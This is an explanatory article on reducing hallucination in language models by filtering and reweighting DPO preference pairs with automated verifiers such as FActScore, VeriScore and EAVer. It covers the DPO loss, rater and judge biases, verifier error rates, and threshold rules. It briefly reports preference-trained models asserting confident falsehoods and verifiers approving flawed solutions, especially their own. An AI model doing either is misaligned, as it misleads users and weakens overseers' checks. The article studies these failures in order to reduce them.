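# Filtering and reweighting preference data with automated verifiers to reduce hallucination

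## What is preference training, and how can it increase hallucination?

Preference training is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large corpus, then usually fine-tune it on example answers. Next, they collect preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected). People supply some of these labels and other models supply the rest. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the chosen ones and less likely to produce responses like the rejected ones.

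A preference label records which of two responses a rater liked more, but the preferred response may still be wrong. When it contains a false statement, training on it makes the model more likely to produce that statement. To try to limit this, developers use an automated verifier, a system that scores responses for factual support without human review. They use the scores to decide which pairs to train on (filtering) and how much each pair should count (reweighting).

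A hallucination here is a statement in a model's response that is false, or that its source (a document or an image) does not support. Researchers use the word differently, as Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. Some mean a factual error. In summarisation and translation, the word covers anything the input text does not support, even if it is true, and for models that describe images, it covers things that are not in the picture. So if a summary adds a correct date that is missing from the article, the date is a hallucination in the second sense but not in the first. Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*, also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither confirms nor refutes.

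### The DPO loss

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses to give any response a score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model towards responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same goal with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, trains directly on the pairs and measures every change against the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The loss on one pair, which training tries to make small, is

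Loss = −log σ(βΔ)

Δ = log [π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)] − log [π(r|x) / π₀(r|x)]

- x is the prompt, c the chosen response and r the rejected response.
- π(c|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the chosen response, and π₀(c|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The same notation applies to r.
- Δ is the preference gap: how much more the trained model favours the chosen over the rejected response than the reference model does, in log-probability. It is zero when training starts.
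- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive constant that the developer sets. In RLHF it is the price of drifting from the reference model. In DPO a smaller β means that Δ has to grow larger before the loss falls by a given amount.

The formula follows from RLHF. For any reward function, the best model under RLHF's penalty gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the log of the response's probability ratio, π/π₀, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, takes the probability that a rater prefers response c to response r to be σ of the difference between the two responses' rewards. The prompt term cancels in the subtraction, leaving σ(βΔ).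 Minimising the loss therefore means making the observed labels as probable as possible. No step in the derivation uses whether a response is true, so truth can affect the loss only through the labels.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of what can go wrong, with two responses to a question about the capital of Australia. One confidently names Sydney and praises it as the country's most iconic city, while the other is just "Canberra". If the rater picks the Sydney response, the1 result is a reversed pair, in which the chosen response is wrong and the rejected response is right.

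If β = 0.1 and Δ has reached 2 partway through training, then βΔ = 0.2, σ(0.2) is about 0.550, and the loss is about 0.598, down from 0.693 at the start. The model has improved by DPO's only measure, even though the odds of "Sydney" over "Canberra" have risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the reference model favoured Canberra by 9 to 1, the trained model now favours it by only 1.2 to 1. The next update strengthens the false answer again, and at Δ = 3 the model favours Sydney by more than 2 to 1.

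The size of a pair's update depends on Δ, because the gradient of the loss contains the factor βσ(−βΔ). This factor multiplies the combined step of raising the chosen response's probability and lowering the rejected one's. With β = 0.1, it is 0.05 at the start of training, when Δ = 0. It falls to 0.045 at Δ = 2 and 0.027 at Δ = 10, and approaches zero as Δ grows further. If the model has moved away from the label, to Δ = −10, the factor is 0.073, and it can never exceed β. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. But the weighting doesn't protect against wrong labels, because a reversed pair gets the most weight when the model has learned the right answer from other pairs, and its updates then oppose theirs.

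### Seven models before and after DPO

Chaduvula and colleagues measured the effect in January 2026. They ran ordinary DPO on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using 45,000 pairs built from Skywork, a public collection of preference data. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored answers to held-out prompts from 0 to 10, in separate passes for factual accuracy and helpfulness. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5 for factual accuracy.

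| Model | Hallucination rate before DPO | After DPO | Helpfulness before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 7.90 | 8.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 4.76 | 5.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 7.21 | 7.33 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 5.57 | 6.36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 4.51 | 5.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 7.30 | 7.34 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 6.79 | 6.98 |

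The hallucination rate rose in five models and fell in two, while helpfulness rose in all seven. The two models whose rate fell had started with by far the highest rates. Preference training may therefore reduce hallucination only in models that hallucinate often, but seven models are too few to settle that.

Some of the changes are small. The rate for Qwen2.5-14B rose by only 0.008, and when the team repeated DPO on Llama-3.2-1B with three random seeds, the average rate was 0.413 with a standard error of 0.007. The training mix was also artificial, because the team added deliberately corrupted answers and balanced the pairs by factuality label. GPT-4o-mini, which again did the labelling, labelled both responses as faulty in 10,000 of the 45,000 pairs.

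Outside tests give weak evidence of the same effect. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, the rate rose in six of the seven models, but Qwen3-8B's rise from 0.017 to 0.020 is a difference of two or three answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy at picking the single correct answer fell from 0.500 to 0.472.

Chaduvula and colleagues blame labels that reward fluency and confidence whether or not the content is correct. A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the labels are the cause, but there is more direct evidence on how raters choose.

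### Why confident errors win comparisons

Raters can judge a response's tone at a glance, but checking its facts takes work. Tian and colleagues cite an estimate that a professional needs about nine minutes to fact-check one generated biography. A rater working through hundreds of comparisons is unlikely to spend that long on each.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 outputs and another group to rate the overall quality of the same outputs. Factual errors lowered the quality ratings, but far less than refusals to answer did. In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or assertively, and checked a sample of the outputs for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in the assertive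 answers. In the cautious answers, they reported more errors than usual, although the researchers found fewer than usual. Assertiveness and rated quality correlated at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues note that it is hard to determine which causes the other.

Tone is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, because models mostly don't sound unsure when they are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A rater who favours the unhedged answer will therefore do only a little better than chance. As a way of telling right answers from wrong ones, hedging scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

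Replacing the human rater with a model does not remove the problem. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as constant as they could. They then compared the preferences of reward models and language-model judges with those of people. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Part of the cause was the training data, again Skywork. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, the label favoured that response 65.5% of the time. Each of these features can win a comparison whether or not the content is true.

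Confidence has the same effect on automated judges, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists "assertiveness" among their biases. When answers are about images, detail can also draw judges away from the correct one. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance.

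Length also matters because a longer answer has room for more mistakes. According to evidence collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among chosen ones, and RLHF amplifies this bias. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary DPO made Llama-2 70B's biographies about 22% longer and raised the average number of errors in each from 26.8 to 35.0. Correct facts also rose, from 21.1 to 24.6, so the share of facts that were correct fell only from 44.7% to 42.3%. On a broader set of fact-seeking instructions, that share rose from 38.6% to 41.6%, even though errors per answer also increased. Whether DPO "increases hallucination" can therefore depend on whether one measures the number of errors per answer or the proportion of stated facts that are wrong.

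Preference training can increase hallucination even when the chosen responses are more accurate than the rejected ones. In a pilot study with Llama-2 7B, Lin and colleagues took chosen biographies from a version of the model that could look things up, and rejected ones from the same model without that help. The chosen biographies were clearly more accurate, but DPO reduced the share of the model's claims that were correct from 35.7% to 23.5%. They attribute the drop to facts in the chosen biographies that the model did not know, because training on these encouraged it to assert unfamiliar things. When both biographies came from the unaided model and an automated fact-checker picked the better one, 41.6% of the trained model's claims were correct.

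This result does not hold in every experiment. Kang and colleagues also used chosen biographies written with retrieved documents, and the score of a chat version of Llama-2 7B rose from 36.8% to 50.2%. The two experiments differ in starting model and in how the researchers built the pairs, and it is unclear which difference matters.

### The origin of verified pairs

In November 2023, Tian and colleagues proposed a remedy that replaced human raters' preferences with an automated fact-check. They sampled several responses to each prompt from the model itself and used GPT-3.5 to split each response into single claims. A smaller model then checked each claim against Wikipedia, a procedure called FActScore, and each response was scored by the fraction of its claims that were supported. For every pair of responses to the same prompt, they labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred and discarded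 ties. Ten biographies of one person yield up to 45 pairs this way, with no human labelling. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

A second version did not use Wikipedia. It turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a model, and used the share that fell into the most common group as a measure of confidence. Both versions reduced errors in biographies. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, the version with the Wikipedia check cut Llama-2 7B's incorrect facts per biography from 5.19 to 2.00 and raised correct facts from 12.19 to 17.06.

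Biographies are a convenient test because accuracy is nearly all that matters in them, but a general assistant also receives creative requests, such as one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. Lin and colleagues designed FLAME in May 2024 to handle both kinds of prompt. The model first classifies each prompt as fact-seeking or not. For fact-seeking prompts, supervised fine-tuning uses the model's own responses instead of human ones, to avoid teaching it unfamiliar facts. At the DPO stage, a retrieval-based checker scores the accuracy of four responses to each fact-seeking prompt. The most and least accurate become a preference pair, unless they differ too much in how well they follow the instruction. FLAME adds these pairs to the ordinary preference pairs, which provides separate training signals for accuracy and helpfulness.

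The classification step mainly protects helpfulness. In one version of the experiment, applying factuality pairs to all prompts reduced errors per biography from 30.3 to 25.3, but it also reduced the share of helpfulness comparisons won against ordinary DPO from 51.7% to 46.8%. The full method produced 28.5 errors per biography, compared with 35.0 for ordinary DPO, and Lin and colleagues reported no loss of helpfulness. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gain in accuracy but could not reproduce the helpfulness result.

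Both of these methods build new pairs from scratch. Developers who already have a preference dataset have to decide what to do with the pairs a verifier flags, knowing that the verifier may be wrong. They can keep a flagged pair for whatever else the model can learn from it, drop it, or down-weight it so that it counts for less in the loss. They can also correct the pair, either by editing out the false statement or by swapping the labels of a reversed pair, as Chaduvula and colleagues do in their method F-DPO. Or they can replace the faulty response with a new one.

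## How does an automated verifier judge a response, and how often is it wrong?

A verifier's flags decide which pairs a developer changes, so a wrong flag becomes an error in the training data. For text, the most common verifiers work claim by claim. In *FActScore* (2023), Min and colleagues set out the procedure that Tian and colleagues later used to build their pairs. It has four steps:

1. A language model splits the response into short claims, each holding one piece of information.
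2. A search finds passages that bear on each claim, in Wikipedia or on the web.
3. A language model reads the passages and labels the claim supported or unsupported.
4. The program divides the number of supported claims (S) by the number of all claims (T). The result, S/T, is the response's factual precision.

A short biography of Marie Curie might split into ten claims. Eight are well-known facts, such as her birth in Warsaw and her 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the verifier finds support for all of them. The ninth, that she shared her 1911 prize in chemistry with her husband, is false, and the verifier labels it unsupported. The tenth, that she taught village children to read while working as a governess, is true, but the verifier also labels it unsupported because none of the search results mention it. The score is 8/10 = 0.8, although nine of the ten claims are true.

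A second biography has eight true claims and two false ones. If the verifier labels only one of the false claims as false, the biography scores 9/10 = 0.9. A developer who builds a preference pair from these scores will mark the less accurate biography as chosen because of two wrong labels out of twenty.

This is why a verifier can look accurate on average and still be a poor filter. Min and colleagues reported that their automated version estimates the score with an error of less than 2%. That error is for a model's average score over many responses, where wrong labels in opposite directions cancel out. A filter acts on one response at a time, and the wrong labels within a single response may not cancel out.

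### What counts as a claim

The score also depends on how the verifier splits the text into claims. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the original method: whether the source supports a claim is not debatable, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Under the second assumption, an error about a Nobel Prize lowers a biography's score no more than an error about a middle name.

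FActScore extracts every statement, which suits biographies but few other kinds of text. SAFE (2024) searches the web instead of Wikipedia and adds steps that rewrite vague claims and discard irrelevant ones. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticised both methods for extracting statements that nobody could check, such as "I am 1000% better". They also found that SAFE split a description of the museum Longwood House into four overlapping claims. Such overlap changes the score. If one of the eight supported claims about Curie were split into four, the precision of the same text would rise from 8/10 to 11/13, or about 0.85.

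VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It processes each sentence with its neighbours so it can replace pronouns such as "she" with names, then uses each claim as a Google query. A language model judges the claim from the titles and snippets of up to ten results. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claim lists to SAFE's 93% of the time. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

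Precision ignores what a response leaves out, so a response whose only claim is correct scores 1.0. VeriScore therefore combines precision with a recall term, which reaches its maximum only when the response has at least K supported claims, where K is the median number of claims across the responses being compared. Neither term checks relevance. When Amatya and colleagues removed claims that were supported but irrelevant, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general fact-seeking instructions.

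Claim-by-claim checking is slow. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), an average response of 14 sentences yields 23 claims and needs about 60 calls to models or search engines, which take around 100 seconds. At that speed, checking both responses in 45,000 pairs, one after another, would take about 104 days.

### The two errors and the audit of VeriScore

A verifier can accept a false claim or reject a true one, and the two errors harm training data differently. When it accepts a false claim, that claim ends up in a chosen response, and DPO then makes the model more likely to generate it.

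The effect of a false rejection depends on how the developer uses the label. If the developer drops the pair, the dataset shrinks and may cover a narrower range of facts. If the developer uses the scores to rank two responses, a false rejection can do as much damage as a false acceptance, because the more accurate response may end up as the rejected one, and training then makes its true statements less likely.

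Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore to measure how often it wrongly accepts or rejects a claim. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims from model responses without seeing VeriScore's labels. For each claim, they had up to ten web search results and judged only whether these supported it. The two annotators gave the same usable label to 203 claims, and VeriScore matched that label on 84% of them. Among these 203, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

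By this measure, VeriScore is strict. In the untrained model's biographies, it accepted about 43 of every 100 claims. If the audit's percentages held there, about 1 of those 43 acceptances and about 20 of the 57 rejections would be wrong. This is a rough estimate, because the audit sample was balanced between accepted and rejected claims and also covered other kinds of prompt. People also found the task hard. The two annotators agreed on only 78% of claims, and both judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims.

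The audit probably understates how many true claims VeriScore rejects. The annotators could not use their own knowledge, and the comparison counted a claim as unsupported if the search results were inconclusive. When VeriScore rejected a true claim for which the search had found no clear evidence, the rejection therefore counted as correct.

### True claims without evidence

"Unsupported" can mean that the evidence contradicts a claim or that there is no evidence either way. Song and colleagues had people sort 320 claims by what the search results showed. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and left about 42% undecided. Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged them with the undecided claims under the label "unsupported". Of the 144 claims with that label, 135 had no clear evidence against them. A filter that uses the label therefore treats the true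 story about Curie's teaching the same as the false one about her prize.

How many claims fall into this group depends heavily on which source the verifier uses. Amatya and colleagues used one verifier to check the same biography claims against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia for every model that wrote at length, falling from 0.351 to 0.140 for the untrained model. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported. Switching sources also changed which models ranked above the untrained one, and it affected scores more than any of the five training methods did.

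The missing facts tend to be of certain kinds. Song and colleagues examined 80 claims by hand and found that the supported ones read like sentences from an encyclopaedia. Unsupported claims often linked two things that no single snippet mentioned together, such as the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era began in 1868. Others, such as the claim that Germany is keeping its competitive edge, would need evidence from many documents. Claims in explanatory answers are also longer, averaging 12 words against 7 in FActScore's biographies, and every part of a claim needs support. A filter may therefore remove little-known details, causal explanations and broad summaries, while keeping names and dates. No one has shown how much this changes what a trained model talks about, but the possibility is a reason to check content coverage as well as precision.

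Better search would fix only some of these errors. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, gave a 9-billion-parameter model 293 claims to check, first with small collections of evidence that annotators had selected. One search returned all the annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, although it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of those 33. It gave a verdict on the other 18, but a safeguard against poorly supported verdicts overrode it.

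Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the researchers switched to full collections of Wikipedia and archived web pages. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that replacing retrieved passages with evidence chosen by annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. On one of the paper's test sets, which covers climate claims, models did worse with retrieved passages than with none.

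Labels can also change from one run to the next. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent the same 293 requests to their model a second time, 20 verdicts changed. Amatya and colleagues found that two runs of VeriScore extracted identical claims from fewer than half of the responses. A pair whose score is close to the threshold may therefore pass the filter in one run and fail it in the next.

### Other kinds of verifier

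An entailment model takes a document and a claim and estimates how likely it is that the document supports the claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents an efficient verifier of this type. Such verifiers suit summarisation, where claims are judged only against the document. They are less reliable for questions about the world, because they can't detect errors in the document and they reject true claims that it omits.

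Hallucination classifiers are trained on examples, often labelled by a larger model. Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GPT-4o's verdicts. Its F1 score against human labels, which combines precision and recall, was 0.841. Such a classifier takes little compute to run, but it can reproduce the larger model's mistakes and may not work as well on newer models' output.

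A general language model can also judge responses without search, using only what it learned in training, as GPT-4o-mini did for Chaduvula and colleagues. It can read the whole response in context and needs only one call. But it cannot check facts it does not know, and the studies in the previous section found that tone and detail can influence such judges.

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) needs no outside evidence or stronger model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and measures whether they agree, on the assumption that fabricated claims vary more between samples than claims the model has learned. The simplest version counts words. According to *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), its score is high when the wording of the main response is likely given the wording of the samples.

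In *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection*, Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues (2024) compare responses by meaning. An entailment model estimates the probability that each of ten samples contradicts the main response, and the average of these probabilities is the response's score. They used this score to filter DPO pairs because splitting every response into claims would have required far more computation.

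Agreement between samples measures confidence, though, and a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in every sample. *SAC3* (2023) tries to catch such errors by also rephrasing the question and asking a second model. In its example, the second model correctly answers that 3691 is prime, which contradicts the answer under test. If both models have learned the same misconception, this check fails too.

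The simplest verifiers for images check a response against a list of objects. CHAIR, a long-standing measure for captions, compares the objects a caption mentions with those that annotators recorded in the image. It detects an invented dog only if "dog" is in its vocabulary, and it does not check colours or positions. It also needs annotated images.

An object detector can check a caption without annotations, because it can search the image for whatever the caption names. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check claims about objects, and has three vision-language models vote on claims about attributes, relations and events. Another language model then weighs the results. On descriptions of images, this system caught 81% of hallucinated claims and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound ones. Real data may be harder, because the researchers removed the 24% of samples on which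 their annotators disagreed. They also trained a small verifier that decides the easy claims and passes the rest to the larger models, which cut calls to those models by 66%.

CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, gives an image and its caption a single similarity score. Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-DPO*, tested whether that score could identify hallucinations. They had GPT-4 add one error to each of 1,000 accurate captions, in three versions: an invented object, a wrong attribute or a wrong relation. They kept the 256 altered captions to which a vision-language model assigned a higher probability than the originals. CLIP scored the accurate caption higher in 83% of the cases with invented objects, but in only 59% for the hardest type of error. Guessing would give 50%. CLIP was also trained mainly on short texts, so the team removed long captions before using it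 to build preference pairs. That is a serious limit, since long descriptions have the most room for hallucination.

### How lenient verifiers are

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) compared verifiers by the share of unsupported claims each one accepted. The test sets were FaStFact-Bench, which has human labels, and one from VeriFastScore, a trained model that extracts and checks all claims in one pass. The older search-based pipelines ran on GPT-4.1.

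| Verifier | Searches per response | Unsupported claims accepted, VeriFastScore test set | Unsupported claims accepted, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | none | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | none | 74% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | none | 69% | 42% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64% | 66% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 57% | 47% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 55% | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38% | 36% |
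| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 42% | 36% |

A small model working from memory accepts almost everything, so filtering with it would remove few false statements. SAFE searches the most of the pipelines but is the most lenient, so more searching doesn't guarantee a stricter verifier. The acceptance rate for unsupported claims can mislead on its own. VeriFastScore and EAVer accept the same share of these claims on FaStFact-Bench, but EAVer scores 74 and VeriFastScore 65 on a measure that weighs supported and unsupported claims equally, which suggests that VeriFastScore rejects more true claims.

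These results seem to conflict with the audit, in which VeriScore almost never accepted an unsupported claim. The most likely reason is that the two studies define a correct label differently. The audit tested whether a verdict followed from a given set of search results, and counted only claims on which both annotators agreed. Zheng and colleagues compared verdicts with existing labels, which a new search may not support. Such labels also contain errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 verifiers on examples from 14 benchmarks and found that about 16% of the data was ambiguous or wrongly labelled, enough to change the verifiers' ranking. Developers can't apply the error rate from the audit or from Zheng and colleagues to their own data, so they need to check a sample of their own pairs by hand.

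A verifier's leniency is partly a general tendency to accept responses, separate from its knowledge. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that check mathematical solutions step by step. Earlier work had shown that such models tend to accept flawed solutions, especially their own and those of related or stronger models, so it is risky to let a model check its own responses. Zhou and colleagues found that the verifier's written explanation often served only to justify a verdict. One verifier approved a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the correct answer is x + 59.

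A verifier may lean towards accepting or rejecting a solution before it writes its explanation. To test this, one study recorded the verifier's internal activity at the paragraph break before each verdict. The researchers averaged the activity before correct rejections, subtracted the average before wrong acceptances, and added the difference to the verifier's activity while it checked new solutions. Without retraining, the verifier caught more errors but also rejected more correct solutions.

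The full method, VerifySteer, first estimates whether the whole solution is correct, then makes the verifier more lenient or strict accordingly. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it scored 3.7 points higher than combining several repeated checks, using a quarter of the compute. The experiments cover only mathematics, where the verifier can find an error by recalculating, which it can't do for a fact such as an obscure date.

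### Verifiers that decide when to search

EAVer replaces the fixed sequence of steps with a single model that manages the whole check. It groups claims about the same person or thing and rates its confidence in each claim. If every rating in a group is high, it judges the group directly. Otherwise, it searches and writes a short note on what it found, which it can reuse for related claims. Zheng and colleagues trained it on 1,447 worked examples from Claude Opus 4.8. In an optional second stage, they applied DPO to pairs of checks that were identical except for the verdicts. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, this second stage lowered the share of unsupported claims accepted from 38.5% to 34.2%.

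The main benefit of choosing when to search is fewer searches, about three per response instead of 16 or more. It is less clear that it improves the verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues removed the confidence check, searches rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per response on FaStFact-Bench, but the share of unsupported claims accepted was almost the same (35.9% with the check and 36.1% without). Pavlíček and colleagues also tested an agent that chose its own searches, without training it for the task, and found no clear gain over a single search, even with the full collections. The same base model accepted about 90% of unsupported claims before EAVer's training, so most of the improvement probably comes from training the model not to accept a claim just because it is plausible.

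## Which pairs should be kept, and how strict should the test be?

The developer needs a rule for deciding, from the verifier's scores, whether to keep or drop each pair. The rule can test the chosen response's score alone, the difference between the two responses' scores, or each response's score separately. These tests can select quite different training data from the same scores.

### Four filtering rules

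Let s(c) be the verifier's score for the chosen response and s(r) its score for the rejected one. Both run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means better support. Four rules are common:

- The chosen-score rule keeps a pair if s(c) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold.
- The gap rule keeps a pair if s(c) − s(r) ≥ δ, where δ is the smallest gap the developer accepts.
- The two-sided rule keeps a pair if s(c) ≥ τ and s(r) < τ′. The chosen response must pass one threshold and the rejected response must fail another, which may be lower.
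- The mixed-prompt rule applies when the developer samples several responses to each prompt. It keeps a prompt only if at least one sample passes the threshold and at least one fails, so it drops prompts whose samples are all clean or all hallucinated.

If the developer pairs the highest-scoring sample with the lowest-scoring one, the mixed-prompt rule is the same as a two-sided rule with a single threshold, because the samples are mixed exactly when the best one passes and the worst one fails.

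Developers sometimes combine these rules. CuratorKIT (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for preparing training data, tests only the chosen response for support in the source, with a default threshold of 0.7. Its separate check of general quality is two-sided and drops a pair if the rejected response also passes. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activity. They use a gap rule with δ = 0.2 and also require the chosen reconstruction to match the original's names and numbers at least as well as the rejected one does.

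The table below applies the four rules to five invented pairs, each made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring of four samples.

| Pair | s(c) | s(r) | Gap | Chosen-score rule (τ = 0.8) | Gap rule (δ = 0.4) | Two-sided rule (τ = 0.8, τ′ = 0.5) | Mixed-prompt rule (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | keep | drop | drop | drop |
| B | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
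| C | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | drop | keep | drop | keep |
| D | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 | drop | keep | drop | drop |
| E | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.37 | keep | drop | keep | keep |

Only pair B passes all four rules, and no two rules keep the same set. The gap rule keeps pair D because the rejected response is so poor that the gap is wide, but the chosen response scores only 0.45, so training would make a doubtful answer more likely. The chosen-score rule keeps pair A, but both of its responses are well supported, so the label has little to do with truth and DPO may make a good response less likely.

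### Ranking pairs by the chosen response

*When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) compares the chosen-score rule with the gap rule. (This is not the Lin who led the work on FLAME.) Lin trained three open vision-language models (Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) with each of two verifiers (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro), giving six combinations.

Most of the experiments used MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. The model being trained sampled four responses to each question. The verifier scored each response from the image and the question, without seeing the correct answer. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

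With Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 41% of the chosen responses were correct before filtering. Part of the reason is that only 58% of the questions had a correct response among the four samples, so even a perfect verifier would have reached 58%. A filter can exceed that limit because it drops questions that the model cannot answer. The chosen-score rule at τ = 0.9 raised the share of correct chosen responses to 64%.

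Lin supports the chosen-score rule with a short proof. Suppose the developer has fixed the share of pairs to keep, and let p be the probability that a pair's chosen response is correct. The expected precision of the kept set is the average p of its pairs. If a kept pair has a lower p than a dropped pair, swapping them raises this average without changing the share kept. The set with the highest expected precision therefore contains the pairs with the largest p. For example, if four pairs have p values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 and the developer keeps two, the highest expected precision is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8.

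The developer does not know p, so the chosen-score rule uses s(c) in its place. The scores need not be accurate probabilities, as long as responses with higher scores are more often right. Under that condition, the selection is still the best possible even if the verifier gives 0.99 to responses that are right only 70% of the time. The gap rule has no such guarantee, because a wide gap can come from a very poor rejected response.

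The proof concerns only precision, so it does not show what share of pairs to keep or whether the model learns most from the most precise set. Lin's measurements with Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini 3.1 Pro give some evidence on both questions.

| Retention | Precision, chosen-score rule | Precision, gap rule | Accuracy gain, chosen-score rule (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.52 | 0.52 | – |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.51 | 8.9 |
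| 60% | 0.81 | 0.49 | 10.8 |
| 40% | 0.87 | 0.47 | 10.2 |
| 20% | 0.92 | – | 7.1 |

The accuracy gains were measured on the same questions that the training pairs came from, although training never used the correct answers. The gains on unseen questions, discussed in the section on stability, were much smaller.

As retention fell from 100% to 40%, precision rose from 0.52 to 0.87 under the chosen-score rule and fell to 0.47 under the gap rule. The pairs with the widest gaps were therefore worse than average. Lin found the same pattern with Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the gap rule reduced precision from 0.54 to 0.40. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, the gap rule reduced precision from 0.52 to 0.45 at 30% retention.

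A likely explanation is that gaps are narrow on easy questions. If all four samples are right and the verifier gives them all high scores, the gap rule drops a pair whose chosen response is almost certainly correct. The rule keeps questions whose samples get very different scores, and these are probably harder for the verifier too.

If this is right, some of the chosen-score rule's precision comes from easy questions that the model has little left to learn from. The result at 20% retention fits that explanation, since precision was highest there but the accuracy gain was lowest. The low gain could also be due to the small number of pairs.

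### How strict the threshold should be

Lin also varied the threshold itself, again with Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Threshold τ | Pairs kept | Chosen-response precision | Share of reversed pairs | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | 0.409 | 0.120 | 2.0 |
| 0.50 | 132 | 0.606 | 0.045 | 10.7 |
| 0.70 | 125 | 0.624 | 0.045 | 10.8 |
| 0.90 | 121 | 0.636 | 0.046 | 10.0 |
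| 0.99 | 119 | 0.639 | 0.047 | 7.8 |

This table starts from the 230 pairs that passed Lin's checks for use in training. The previous table used a broader pool from before those checks, so unfiltered precision is 0.52 there and 0.409 here, and the precision figures in the two tables are not directly comparable.

Most of the benefit came from applying any threshold at all. At 0.50, the filter dropped 98 pairs. The precision figures imply that the chosen response was wrong in about 84 of these and right in about 14. The number of reversed pairs fell from about 28 to 6. The chosen response was still wrong in about 52 of the 132 remaining pairs. In most of those, the rejected response was wrong too, so the model learned to prefer one wrong answer to another.

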